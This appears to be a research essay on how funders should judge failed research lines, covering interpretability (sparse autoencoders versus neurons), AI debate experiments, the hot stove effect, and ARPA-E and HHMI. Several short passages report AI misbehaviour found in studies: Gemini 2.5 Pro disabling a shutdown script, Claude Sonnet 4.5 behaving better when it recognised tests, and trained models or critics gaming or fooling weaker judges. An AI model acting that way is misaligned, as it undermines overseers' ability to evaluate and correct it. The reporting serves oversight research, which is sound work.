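In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, cast doubt on superposition, a founding assumption of SAE research that he had helped make the case for years earlier. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026), he argues that he and others misread the evidence. They had presented one circuit in an image model as an example of superposition. It was the only example they showed and, he writes, "the only one I ever saw". He now thinks that no unrelated concept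 was hidden there. He also thinks the neuron that responded to cats and cars detects a V shape they share.

A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In another study that year, Anthropic's researchers rated neurons on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0. From preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, a newer model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately. Another 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand 2% to 4%. These results come from different models, tools and definitions, so comparing them does not show how much clearer neurons have become. Cammarata warns that his estimate depends on what counts as a single job, and he calls the essay a working hypothesis.

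Part of the earlier pessimism may have come from poor measurement. One neuron that seemed to combine the *Titanic* with unrelated subjects often predicts that the next word will be "boat". The tool that described the neuron used only the preceding text, so its description left out this connection. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give a similar example from Anthropic's fellowship programme. One neuron is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Both times it pushes the model towards the word "John", but the automatic description of when it is active doesn't mention the name. When they examined what neurons contribute to a model's output, they found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This doesn't show that each neuron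 has a single meaning, since a neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions.

Neurons have also done well against SAEs on sparsity, which SAEs are trained for: *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as SAE features do. Neurons come with the model, while an SAE takes considerable computing power to train, so this comparison would have been useful much earlier.

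The newer measures have weaknesses too. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, show that removing the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied in one model raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. They could also use short descriptions to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage. But they compared these passages with random text, and a passage about ships is easier to tell from a random passage than from another about the sea. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Each neuron might be clear while there are still far too many for a person to follow. Nobody has yet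 published an independent test of the 90% figure.

Other researchers are sceptical. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people so far understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. Investors may act before these doubts are resolved. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. His interest suggests that the idea looks promising, as SAEs also did in 2023.

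Neurons have so far performed much like SAEs on practical tasks. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, though better than keyword search. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. If these results hold up, neurons may offer much of what SAEs offered while requiring less compute.

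### What a funder could have concluded

In 2023, a funder had a plausible theory, readable features from one small model, and no evidence that those features were useful for anything. That was enough to justify an exploratory grant, but not to treat lower reconstruction error as a reason for the next one. Linear probes already existed, so the funder could have required a comparison with one before renewing the grant. Some delay was unavoidable, because researchers first had to train SAEs on models good enough to recognise a harmful request. But much of the wait resulted from what people chose to measure. Once the Google DeepMind team had its SAEs, the decisive test needed fewer than 10,000 prompts and didn't require years of follow-up.

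By mid-2025, the evidence supported spending much less on making SAEs slightly better at reconstruction, but still funding some work on why they fell short and on their use in audits. The same tests were surprisingly little help in deciding whether to stop funding interpretability altogether. The linear probe that beat the SAEs also uses a model's internal activations, and its score of 0.999 suggests that they contain useful information in an accessible form. But the success of such a simple tool weakens the case for paying for more elaborate ones. A funder could reasonably become more optimistic about using interpretability while expecting less from another research grant.

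People who saw SAEs fail could conclude that the method is weak, that its measures were poor, or that interpretability is a poor bet. The evidence is strongest that the measures were poor. It comes from results on untrained networks, from the gap between the usual scores and practical results, and from people who had used the measures. SAEs do seem weak at detecting known concepts, at least in the forms researchers have tested, but not at every kind of discovery.

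The third conclusion has held up less well since 2025. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, the rate of misbehaviour fell to 0% because the model had become better at recognising tests. Researchers found a direction in its activations associated with this recognition and subtracted it, and the rate rose to roughly 8%. This was a success for interpretability, but SAEs disappointed again because they did no better than this simple method.

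A method that trains on reconstruction had a more surprising success. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from the description. The training didn't directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, but they became more informative as it went on. The researchers could tell that the descriptions were useful because they also tested them on audits, where they helped to examine Claude Opus 4.6, and AI agents that used them beat the alternatives at investigating models that had been given flaws deliberately. Reconstruction error may therefore be a better guide for this method than for SAEs, much as a medical surrogate can be valid for one treatment and not for another.

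The most ambitious aim, a nearly complete account of how a large model works, remains in doubt. Nanda told Wiblin that it was probably dead, while Cammarata now thinks the outlook may be far better than he had feared. Anthropic's interpretability team moved away from that aim over the past year. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the team now favours work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output reveals less. This makes interpretability more urgent. A team could change direction for that reason even if its earlier research had been going well, so a funder should not count the decision as another failure of SAEs.

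Funders are especially likely to draw too broad a lesson when nobody has worked out how a method is supposed to help, as with Ajeya Cotra's emergency grants for interpretability. It is then hard to say which belief funders should change when an SAE disappoints. The belief in superposition may also have begun with too broad a lesson, since a few strange neurons in one old image model persuaded much of the field that neurons in general were not worth studying.

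### Judging interpretability by tasks with checkable answers

Nanda and colleagues propose that researchers test their work on "proxy tasks", which give an objective result on today's models and stand in for a larger goal that nobody can measure yet. Success on a proxy task should make the researcher believe that the larger goal is closer. Finding a model's hidden goal in a blind audit meets this criterion, but lowering reconstruction error does not, because Nanda and colleagues see no clear goal that it stands in for. A proxy task can also be a prediction. If researchers think they understand why a model behaves in a certain way, they should be able to predict what change would stop it.

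One of the team's own investigations shows how quick this can be. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down, which looked like resistance to human control. Researchers read its written reasoning and suspected it was confused because it could not both finish its work and allow the shutdown. When they added an instruction that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. They needed no special tools, and they would have learned at once if their guess was wrong.

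The team lets researchers explore freely at first, but for a fixed time. It aims to know within two weeks whether a direction is working, and advises others who want to continue without a task to extend the time only once. Two weeks would be far too short for most grants, and Nanda and colleagues accept that some research needs longer, but a funder can still set a deadline before it knows the results.

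Critics object that such tasks may leave out what matters most. One commenter on the proposal argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and that a demand for results within ten years would have discouraged them. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that researchers who aim at both understanding and a score will end up pursuing only the score. Its example is the method that describes activations in words, where a user can't trace which part of an activation produced a description, and the description may be invented. On this view, a good audit result could make people trust a tool they understand no better than they understand the model.

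Goodhart's law also applies to these tasks, as both Nanda and colleagues and *Balancing Rigor and Utility* acknowledge. A lie detector that responds only when a model writes that it is about to lie could score very well on a benchmark but miss a model that deceives strategically. A goal that researchers plant in a model may be easier to find than one that develops during ordinary training. The most important cases involve future models, and no task on current models can show for certain that a method will work on future ones.

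Nanda and colleagues concede that undirected research might produce the greatest breakthroughs, and their team disagrees about how much of it to support. They want some of it to continue, but they think most researchers already find it more attractive than practical tests, so the next person should probably move towards the tests. That seems right, given that researchers in the field spent much of 2024 improving a score they couldn't interpret, though it depends on how many people have already moved.

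Lindsey's team at Anthropic partly answers the critics by following its curiosity while investigating a model and using objective tasks mainly at the end, to check what it has found. That is enough for a funder, which only needs to know whether the work succeeded when it makes its next decision. Until then, it could leave the researchers alone and pay a separate group to choose the tasks and keep them secret, so that nobody could tune a method to them. The group should compare the method with the strongest simple alternative in every test and also run it on an untrained network. If the researchers can't name any result that would count against them by the renewal date, the grant may still be worth making for its direct value, but the funder shouldn't expect to learn much from it.

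## Early failures that did not settle the question: research on AI debate

Research on AI debate, a proposed way of supervising AI systems, began with disappointing results, whereas sparse autoencoders scored better and better before doing poorly in practical tests. By the end of 2022, researchers had found a flaw in debate that they could not fix, and two experiments with human readers had shown no benefit. Experiments with different designs have since found that debate often helps, though sometimes only a little. A funder that gave up on debate in 2022 would have had respectable evidence for doing so, but it could not have learned from its own grants what it had missed.

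### How debate is supposed to work

AI companies train their systems partly on people's ratings of their answers, which works badly when the raters cannot tell good answers from bad ones. To address this, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two equally capable AI systems by having them debate each other. Both systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Christiano and Amodei had both advised Open Philanthropy on MIRI's papers.

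If the question is where to go on holiday, one system might suggest Alaska and the other Bali, which the judge prefers. The first system then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to have thought of any of this beforehand.

The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". For some problems this is provable. A judge who can test whether one number is prime, but cannot count the primes up to a million, could still check a system's count. The system must also give counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of these counts is wrong too, and the opponent identifies which. They split that half in the same way, and after about 20 splits they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests. Irving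 and colleagues showed that debate could in theory let a judge with modest computing power settle a very large class of problems, including many that would take far too long to work through directly. The proof assumes that both systems play perfectly, however much computation this takes.

The only machine learning experiment in "AI safety via debate" used images of handwritten digits. A program that saw six pixels of an image identified the digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random, and 88.9% of the time when two competing agents chose them. The test was easy because the agents could not misreport a pixel.

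### The early setbacks

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates at OpenAI in which people played both debaters, mostly on counterintuitive physics questions. The team found several ways to cheat and changed the rules to prevent them. For example, a dishonest debater could make an ambiguous claim and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. The new rules let the opponent question a saved copy of the debater, which would not know how the debate had continued.

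The team could not fix a problem it called obfuscated arguments. The team's simplest example is RSA-2048, a very large number known not to be prime, although nobody knows its factors. A dishonest debater claims that the number has no factors because it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. One of these statements must be false, but the honest debater cannot say which without doing much of the work of finding the factors.

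In the physics debates, a dishonest debater could build a long argument in which both sides knew the conclusion was wrong but neither knew which step was wrong. If one step in 100 is wrong and the judge checks ten at random, the judge will miss the error 90% of the time. Honest arguments could look much the same. The team wrote out two, and each had about 30 steps when it was less than half complete. Barnes and Christiano thought that many important decisions could not be justified by arguments short or robust enough for debate to check. They had run small experiments to find the method's limits, so they had no success rate to report, but they gave a reason to expect trouble on the hard questions debate was meant for.

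Two years later, Samuel Bowman's group at New York University tested whether debate helped people. In the first experiment, reported in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), the group hired writers to read science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words and argue for a right or a wrong answer to each question, quoting passages in support. Another 194 people then chose between the two answers, with 90 seconds to look at the story. Some saw only the story, some also saw the quotations, and some saw the arguments as well. The quotations helped people choose the right answer, but adding the arguments did not help them further.

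One possible reason was that the writers had not answered each other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore added counter-arguments and chose the 16 most accurate of 32 candidate judges. These judges did slightly worse with the arguments than without them, though the difference was not statistically significant. The paper concluded that debate was not a helpful format for such questions.

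### Different tests, different results

Bowman continued with debate. In a talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, he described debate between AI systems with a human moderator as his group's main agenda for this kind of supervision. In autumn 2022, around the time of the second null result, the group began piloting a new design. Judges could now see only the passages of the story that the debaters quoted. They could ask questions and continue for as many rounds as they liked, with a small penalty to their score. Most of the debaters belonged to the university's debate team.

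*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) compared debate with "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, a difference that was only just statistically significant. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate had no advantage.

AI debaters did better within months. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had a newer version of GPT-4 write 16 versions of each argument and a model pick the most persuasive. Both human and AI judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. More persuasive debaters also made an AI judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. One would hope to see this pattern if debate is to work with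 stronger systems.

| Experiment | Debaters | Judges' access to the story | Correct in the comparison | Correct with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, April 2022 | People | 90 seconds | 73% (quotations only) | 72% |
| Parrish and colleagues, October 2022 | People | Up to 5 minutes | 75% (quotations only) | 72% |
| Michael and colleagues | People | Quotations only | 74% (consultancy) | 84% |
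| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | Quotations only | 80% (consultancy) | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | GPT-4-Turbo | Quotations only | 78% (consultancy), 60% (no help) | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI judges | GPT-4-Turbo | Quotations only | 54% (consultancy), 48% (no help) | 76% |

(The figures for April 2022 cover about half of that experiment's questions.)

These results can all be correct because the comparisons differ. In 2022 the judges could look at the story, and debate had to help them more than the same quotations without arguments. In the later experiments, debate had to help more than an adviser who lied half the time, or than no information about the story. Those standards are lower, but they may better reflect the position of a person supervising an AI system that knows far more.

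Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared debate with consultancy and with a judge answering alone, using AI judges on nine tasks (*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, 2024). Debate beat consultancy on every task, though the team called consultancy a weak baseline. Debate clearly beat the judge answering alone only where the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. On mathematics, coding and logic questions that everyone could see in full, this advantage was small or absent. The null results of 2022 were therefore a fair indication of how debate performed when the judge already had the relevant information.

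### A partial answer to the 2020 problem, and the newest tests

According to the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), a dishonest debater in earlier protocols could use a strategy that takes little computation to force an honest opponent into very hard computation. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) gives a set of rules under which an honest debater need not find the error hidden in its opponent's argument. One debater, the prover, breaks its argument into steps, and the other, the estimator, states a probability that each step is correct. The prover can then challenge any of the probabilities.

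If one step of a 100-step argument is wrong and nobody knows which, the estimator can give each step a 99% chance of being correct. The prover cannot show that any of these estimates is too low or too high without knowing where the error is. If the steps are treated as independent, the whole argument has only a 37% chance of being sound (0.99^100), so the judge should not accept it.

An honest argument with 100 correct steps would look just as weak if the estimator gave each step a 99% probability of being correct. The guarantee therefore requires true answers to have arguments whose conclusions still hold despite small errors in these estimates. It is unknown whether the important questions have such arguments, and researchers who discussed the result online disagreed about how much it should change views of the 2020 problem.

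The experiments of 2026 are more favourable to debate than those of 2022, with large exceptions. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used code and logic puzzles that the judge could see in full. The judge was scored on a measure that balances recognising right and wrong answers. Adding an AI critic raised this score by 7 to 16 percentage points for three of five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two. It helped where the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them, but five pairs are too few to confirm that these conditions explain the difference.

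Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy held up for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. In early runs, the critic learned to overwhelm the judge with long objections and won almost every time until the team limited the length of its objections. A similar experiment by Wells and colleagues the same year also improved accuracy but produced a critic that fooled the judge.

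People still seem to gain more from debate than weaker AI judges do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about unfamiliar scientific topics and arranged for about half of them to start with a wrong general belief. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate but did not improve after a consultancy. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

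### What a funder could have known in 2022

OpenAI, and later Google DeepMind, did much of this work with their own staff. Grants mattered more for the university experiments. Eric and Wendy Schmidt's philanthropy, Samsung, Apple and the US National Science Foundation supported the study that produced the first null result. The 2023 acknowledgements also list Open Philanthropy and describe its money and the Schmidts' as support for Bowman. Khan and three colleagues had support from sources including the Effective Ventures Fund, a British research council and the MATS training programme.

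Funders had also backed related experiments before any of these. Ought, a small non-profit, tested whether people could solve a hard problem together if each of them saw only a small piece of it, which is close to what a judge must do in a recursive debate. Open Philanthropy began supporting it in 2018. The Long-Term Future Fund had made it two grants by early 2019, partly to show what sort of organisation it wanted to support and partly to make Ought less dependent on its two main donors. The fund thought the approach was worth trying, but in explaining the grants, it did not say what result would change its mind. In 2020 Ought reported that people who each saw one step of an argument about a film review could catch some bad arguments, but often disagreed about whether a step was valid.

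By late 2022, then, a funder would have seen one unsolved theoretical problem, two null results and a mixed one. As a rough guess, each null result might have had a 70% chance of occurring if debate was a good method and a 90% chance if it was not. Two independent results of this kind would lower a 20% chance that debate is good to 13%. (These two used the same kind of story and many of the same arguments, so the drop should be smaller.)

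In the earlier worked example, the full programme needed a 25% chance of success to break even, so the funder would not have been running it. The null results mainly affect which further tests are worth buying. At 13%, the value of a 70/30 test falls from $1.8 million to about $0.1 million, but an 80/20 test is still worth $1.4 million, more than the $1 million it costs. Such a funder should refuse a third experiment of the same kind but be willing to fund a distinctly better one. A funder who also halved the odds because of the 2020 problem would be at 7%, where even the 80/20 test is worth nothing. Stopping in 2022 was therefore not an obvious mistake, and the decision depended heavily on how seriously the funder took the theory.

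Recording the conclusion as "debate doesn't work" would have been a mistake even then. The first null-result paper described its experiment as "not strong evidence against the broad potential usefulness" of such methods. The quotations alone raised accuracy from 68% to 73%, so the experiment could detect an improvement of that size with these judges and questions. But quoting evidence is part of what a debater does, and the comparison group also received the quotations. The experiment therefore tested whether the arguments helped beyond the quoted evidence, a narrower question than whether debate helps.

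The funder could also have asked whether the experiment had come too early. Debate is a method for supervising AI systems that argue well, but in 2022 researchers had to use people as the debaters. Using GPT-4 instead did not help in 2023. Using its successor did help in 2024, but the researchers also took more care to select good arguments, so it is unclear how much the newer model contributed. Debate should work better as models improve if the experiment was only too early, but it may work worse if the method has a fundamental flaw, because stronger debaters would also be better at building obfuscated arguments.

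Poor implementation is harder for an outsider to recognise. Anyone who had seen only Google DeepMind's first training runs, in which the critic was long-winded, would have concluded that debate training fails. A 150-word limit was enough to reverse that conclusion. The people running an experiment usually know about such defects first, so a funder should ask them what they would change and how much it would cost before closing a line of research. Bowman's group could have given a detailed answer in autumn 2022.

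### The hot stove effect

In 2001 the organisation theorists Jerker Denrell and James March described a general problem in learning. They named it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, or on a cold one. People repeat what has gone well and avoid what has gone badly, so they find out when they have overrated an option but get no further evidence to correct them when they have underrated one.

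The effect can be large, as in the case of a funder choosing between two lines of research. An established line always returns 10 units of value per grant. A new line returns 30 units half the time and nothing otherwise, so it averages 15 and is the better choice, but the funder doesn't know this. The funder tries the new line once, then always supports whichever line has the higher average so far, staying with the new one if the averages are equal.

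Half the time the first grant returns nothing, and the funder never tries the new line again. Otherwise it continues, but a run of bad luck may still pull the average below 10. Each success puts the new line 20 units ahead of what the established one would have returned, and each failure costs it 10. If q is the chance that the new line ever falls behind from level terms, then

q = 1/2 + 1/2 × q³

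because after a success it must lose 10 units of ground three times over. The solution is about 0.62. The funder thus has a 62% chance of permanently abandoning a line that is half as good again as the one it keeps.

If the new line instead succeeds only 20% of the time, it averages 6 and the funder should drop it. There is a one in five chance that the first grant succeeds and misleads the funder. The funder then makes seven or eight more grants on average before the line falls behind, but it is certain to drop the line eventually. This funder therefore loses some money when it is too optimistic about a line, but may never correct its mistake when it is too pessimistic. Novel and risky research suffers most because it is the most likely to begin with a failure.

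This asymmetry holds only if continued funding produces clear results. When feedback is slow and ambiguous, a funder can also stay enthusiastic about a bad line of research for years. The example also ignores what a funder can learn from work it didn't fund. Debate had other supporters, so a funder who left in 2022 could still have read the 2024 results. The hot stove effect is more dangerous in a field where one funder pays for most of the work, because when that funder stops, nobody else produces the missing evidence.

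### Success credited to the wrong cause

In 1988, Barbara Levitt and James March described a related error they called superstitious learning. An organisation has a vivid experience of success or failure but is wrong about what caused it. A company that reorganises just before an economic boom may conclude that the reorganisation worked.

Funders could make the same error about debate's success. Elasky and colleagues found that removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference to the judge, and that a single independent critique provided most of the benefit. In the story experiments, much of the gain over an unaided judge must have come from learning what was in a hidden text. Both findings suggest cheaper ways to get the same improvement, at least when researchers use debate to check answers. A funder who read only the 2023 and 2024 results might instead credit the exchange of arguments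 and pay for protocols with more rounds. When Kenton and colleagues used debate in training, however, an extra round did help compensate for a weaker judge.

The remedy is to remove parts of a successful method one at a time and check whether it still works. This usually costs far less than the original research. The results determine what the next grant should pay for, though funders may find such studies unexciting.

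### When a failed line deserves another test

Returning to every failed line would also be expensive, since most of them fail because they are bad. In the two-line example, the funder could promise every new line three grants before judging it. That would cut the chance of abandoning the good line from 62% to 42%, but the funder would spend about five grants on each bad line instead of two and a half. If the funder will make only ten grants in all, the promise is worthwhile if at least about 40% of new lines are as good as the good line in the example. If it will make 90, about 10% is enough, because it has much longer to benefit from a good line it keeps.

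Even a bad idea will also eventually look promising if it is tested enough times, just as asking enough experts will eventually turn up an enthusiast. A funder should count the earlier failures when judging a later success, and be suspicious if the researchers changed the test ten times before getting a good result.

A second test is easiest to justify when something related to the cause of the first failure has changed. Hiding the story from the judges qualified because the group specifically suspected that access to it made the arguments redundant. Waiting for better AI debaters also qualified. A team's wish to try again is not enough unless the team can say what went wrong. The new test should also be better than the old one at telling good methods from bad, and the decision that depends on it must still be open. A weaker justification can be enough when the test costs little compared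 with a wrong decision. The 2023 experiment took nearly a year and had 19 participants, which is a small expense compared with training a leading AI system by a method that doesn't work.

When a funder closes a line of research, it can write down what would make it reconsider. For debate in 2022, it might have planned to look again once AI models could argue about a long text as well as a student debater, or once someone tested judges who could not see the text. Either condition would have been easy to check once a year, and both had been met by early 2024. The 2020 problem should have its own note. The prover-estimator rules directly target the cause of that failure, and a fair test would apply them to the same physics questions on which the old rules failed.

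## When to stop a project and when to tolerate failure: ARPA-E and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute

A funder can act on interim results before a grant ends. The Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), which funds risky energy technology for the US government, reviews its projects every quarter and can change or end them. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American charity, instead chooses biomedical scientists, supports them for years and lets them decide what to study. Both are well known for backing ambitious research, so it isn't obvious which one a funder of exploratory grants should copy.

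### Quarterly reviews at ARPA-E

ARPA-E began making grants in 2009 on the model of DARPA, the US military's research agency. By March 2026 it had given $4.21 billion to more than 1,700 projects, according to AAU (2026), an association of research universities. Its programme directors are mostly scientists and engineers on three-year terms. Each designs a programme around a measurable target, chooses the projects and manages them. For example, one programme on storing electricity for the grid considered only ideas with a projected cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour.

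The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) reports Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney's analysis of ARPA-E's internal records from its first six years. Each quarter, the director rates a project green if it is on track, yellow if it has missed milestones but can recover, and red if it has missed a major milestone and may not recover. Of the ratings, 55% were green, 38% yellow and 7% red. A project usually kept its rating from one quarter to the next, but many projects in trouble recovered.

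| Rating this quarter | Red next quarter | Yellow next quarter | Green next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| Yellow | 8% | 71% | 21% |
| Green | 1% | 21% | 78% |

If a project's next rating depended only on its current one, about three-quarters of red projects would no longer be red a year later. The true share is probably lower, because the table leaves out projects that ended while red, and some projects are persistently worse than others. Still, some projects with several red quarters in a row recovered and ran to full term. A rule ending every project after two red quarters would have stopped them, but ARPA-E had no such rule.

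The law requires ARPA-E's directors to recommend ending projects that fail to meet expectations, but the agency ended only 25 of 440 completed projects early. About 39% of projects were rated red in at least one quarter. If that share holds for the 440, the agency stopped at most about one in seven of the projects ever rated red. If the 25 were of average size ($2.3 million) and were stopped halfway, ending them saved about $29 million out of roughly $1 billion.

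Directors changed projects far more often than they ended them. The average project gained $0.2 million and half a year, and at least 45% of projects had milestones added or deleted. When a team missed a target, the director tried to find out why, and might lower the target, postpone it or drop it. If a team met a target easily, the director might make the next one harder. These changes probably helped directors learn about each project, but they make the ratings hard to interpret, because a project could go from red to green when the research improved or when the director changed the target. Goldstein and Kearney could not separate the two because ARPA-E had not systematically recorded why milestones changed.

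Outside events can also affect a rating. SEJ's *Energy Department Review Led To Delays At Green Projects* reports that a government review of Energy Department funding in 2017 caused staffing and investment problems at energy projects. A milestone missed in the summer of 2017 would therefore be weak evidence about a team's technology.

Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold 'em*, examined how directors used their powers and found that staff often changed projects, especially their timelines, and responded more to poor performance than to strong. Projects that had lost time or money were less likely to produce early research outputs than others that ended up a similar size. This suggests that directors cut the weaker projects. But a cut can also disrupt good work, and nobody knows what the same projects would have produced with their full budgets.

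Being able to stop projects may let an agency take more risk at the start. About half of the projects ARPA-E funded would have been rejected if it had chosen the applications with the best review scores. Among applications with the same average score, directors were more likely to choose one on which reviewers disagreed. In a separate analysis, Goldstein and Kearney found no significant loss in short-term performance from these choices. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2018), in *Funding Breakthrough Research*, argue that the power to choose projects and the power to stop them belong together, because stopping failing projects offsets the extra risk of funding controversial ones.

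There is much less evidence on final outcomes. Goldstein told Federal News Network that she used patents as a proxy because cheaper energy and new products take too long to appear. A newer National Academies review credits ARPA-E's $4 billion with attracting more than $20 billion in further funding and producing more than 1,400 patents, according to Grist. These are also intermediate results, and they don't show how much of the success came from the power to end projects.

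### Manso's case for tolerating early failure

In *Motivating Innovation* (2011), the economist Gustavo Manso argued that punishing early failure discourages people from exploring. In his model, a researcher can either use a familiar method or try a new one that will probably fail but might prove better. The funder sees the results but not which method the researcher chose.

A simple example shows why the funder's rule matters. Suppose a scientist has five years of funding and can use a familiar method or a new one. The familiar method gives a useful result in half of all years. There is a 25% chance that the new method gives a useful result every year and a 75% chance that it never does, and a one-year trial reveals which. Using the familiar method for all five years gives 2.5 useful results on average. Trying the new method first, and returning to the familiar one if it fails, gives an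 average of 2.75 (25% × 5 plus 75% × 2).

If the funder ends the grant after an unproductive first year, the familiar method gives 1.5 results on average and the new one 1.25. A scientist who wants useful results will then choose the familiar method, although the new one would be the better choice without this rule. A bonus for early success would also favor the familiar method, because it is twice as likely to succeed in the first year.

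Manso concluded that a funder who wants exploration should tolerate or even reward early failure, and reward long-term success. He also thought researchers needed timely feedback. In the example, the new method is worth trying only because the scientist learns within a year whether it works. If finding out took all five years, trying it would give just 1.25 useful results, even with a tolerant funder. A tolerant funder lets the scientist decide whether to change course, but the scientist still needs evidence to make that decision.

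The argument doesn't apply to research that improves a known technology. In Manso's model, such work does best with ordinary rewards for short-term performance and strict rules for ending failing projects.

### The HHMI comparison

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso 2009; journal version 2011) tested the argument on biomedical scientists. HHMI tolerates early failure and gives its investigators great freedom to experiment. NIH grants have shorter review cycles and predefined goals, and NIH is less forgiving of failure when it decides on renewals.

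The researchers tracked the work of 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995, following them until 2006. HHMI chooses people who are already very successful, so comparing them with average scientists would be unfair. The main comparison group was 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, and a second group was 92 scientists with special NIH awards for highly promising projects.

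The researchers used each scientist's earlier record to estimate their probability of being appointed by HHMI, then gave more weight to comparison scientists who resembled HHMI's choices (propensity-score weighting). They then compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments (difference-in-differences). This comparison removes any advantage that HHMI's scientists already had and that would have stayed constant without the appointments.

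Relative to the prize winners, HHMI's investigators published an estimated 39% more papers after their appointments and 96% more papers that were among the most-cited 1%. They also published 35% more flops, meaning papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work, after adjusting for the papers' age. The researchers took the flops as a sign of greater risk-taking, since scientists who had simply become better should have had fewer of them.

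That interpretation is reasonable, but the number of flops grew about as much as total output, so roughly the same share of papers flopped. The share that became top papers rose by about 40%. HHMI's investigators also seemed to take up new lines of inquiry, as measured partly by new keywords. The results for top papers and new topics are therefore better evidence of exploration than the flops are.

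Nintil, a blog that covers science funding, calls the effect huge and "perhaps too good to be true". The weighting adjusts only for differences that the researchers could measure, and HHMI's selectors may have recognised promise that did not yet show in a scientist's record. HHMI also offered generous funding, freedom and prestige along with its patience, and the comparison cannot show which of these mattered most. Prestige alone might attract some citations. The scientists were also a small elite, and Azoulay was unsure how well the approach would work at a larger scale.

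HHMI also learns something different from its funding than ARPA-E does. After several years, HHMI can judge whether a scientist chooses good problems. It learns less about whether a particular line of research deserves a larger programme, because the scientist may have dropped that line for good reasons that HHMI never heard.

### What a stopping rule is worth

ARPA-E's practice conflicts less with Manso's argument than it first appears. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues point out that directors do much of the exploration at such agencies, and that they can tolerate failure as they choose and manage projects. A director can end one project and continue with several others, but the research team has more to lose and may therefore propose safer work.

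A hypothetical funder supports 100 projects that each cost $1 million a year for three years. Ten would succeed if finished, and each success is worth $40 million. If the funder lets every project finish, it gains $400 million minus $300 million, or $100 million. It could instead end every project that misses a first-year milestone. If 70% of the projects that would succeed and 30% of the others reach the milestone, this rule saves two years of funding on 66 projects, or $132 million, but loses three successes worth a total of $120 million, for a net gain of only $12 million. If those rates were 55% and 45%, the rule would save $108 million but lose $180 million in successes, so the funder would do better to ignore the milestone.

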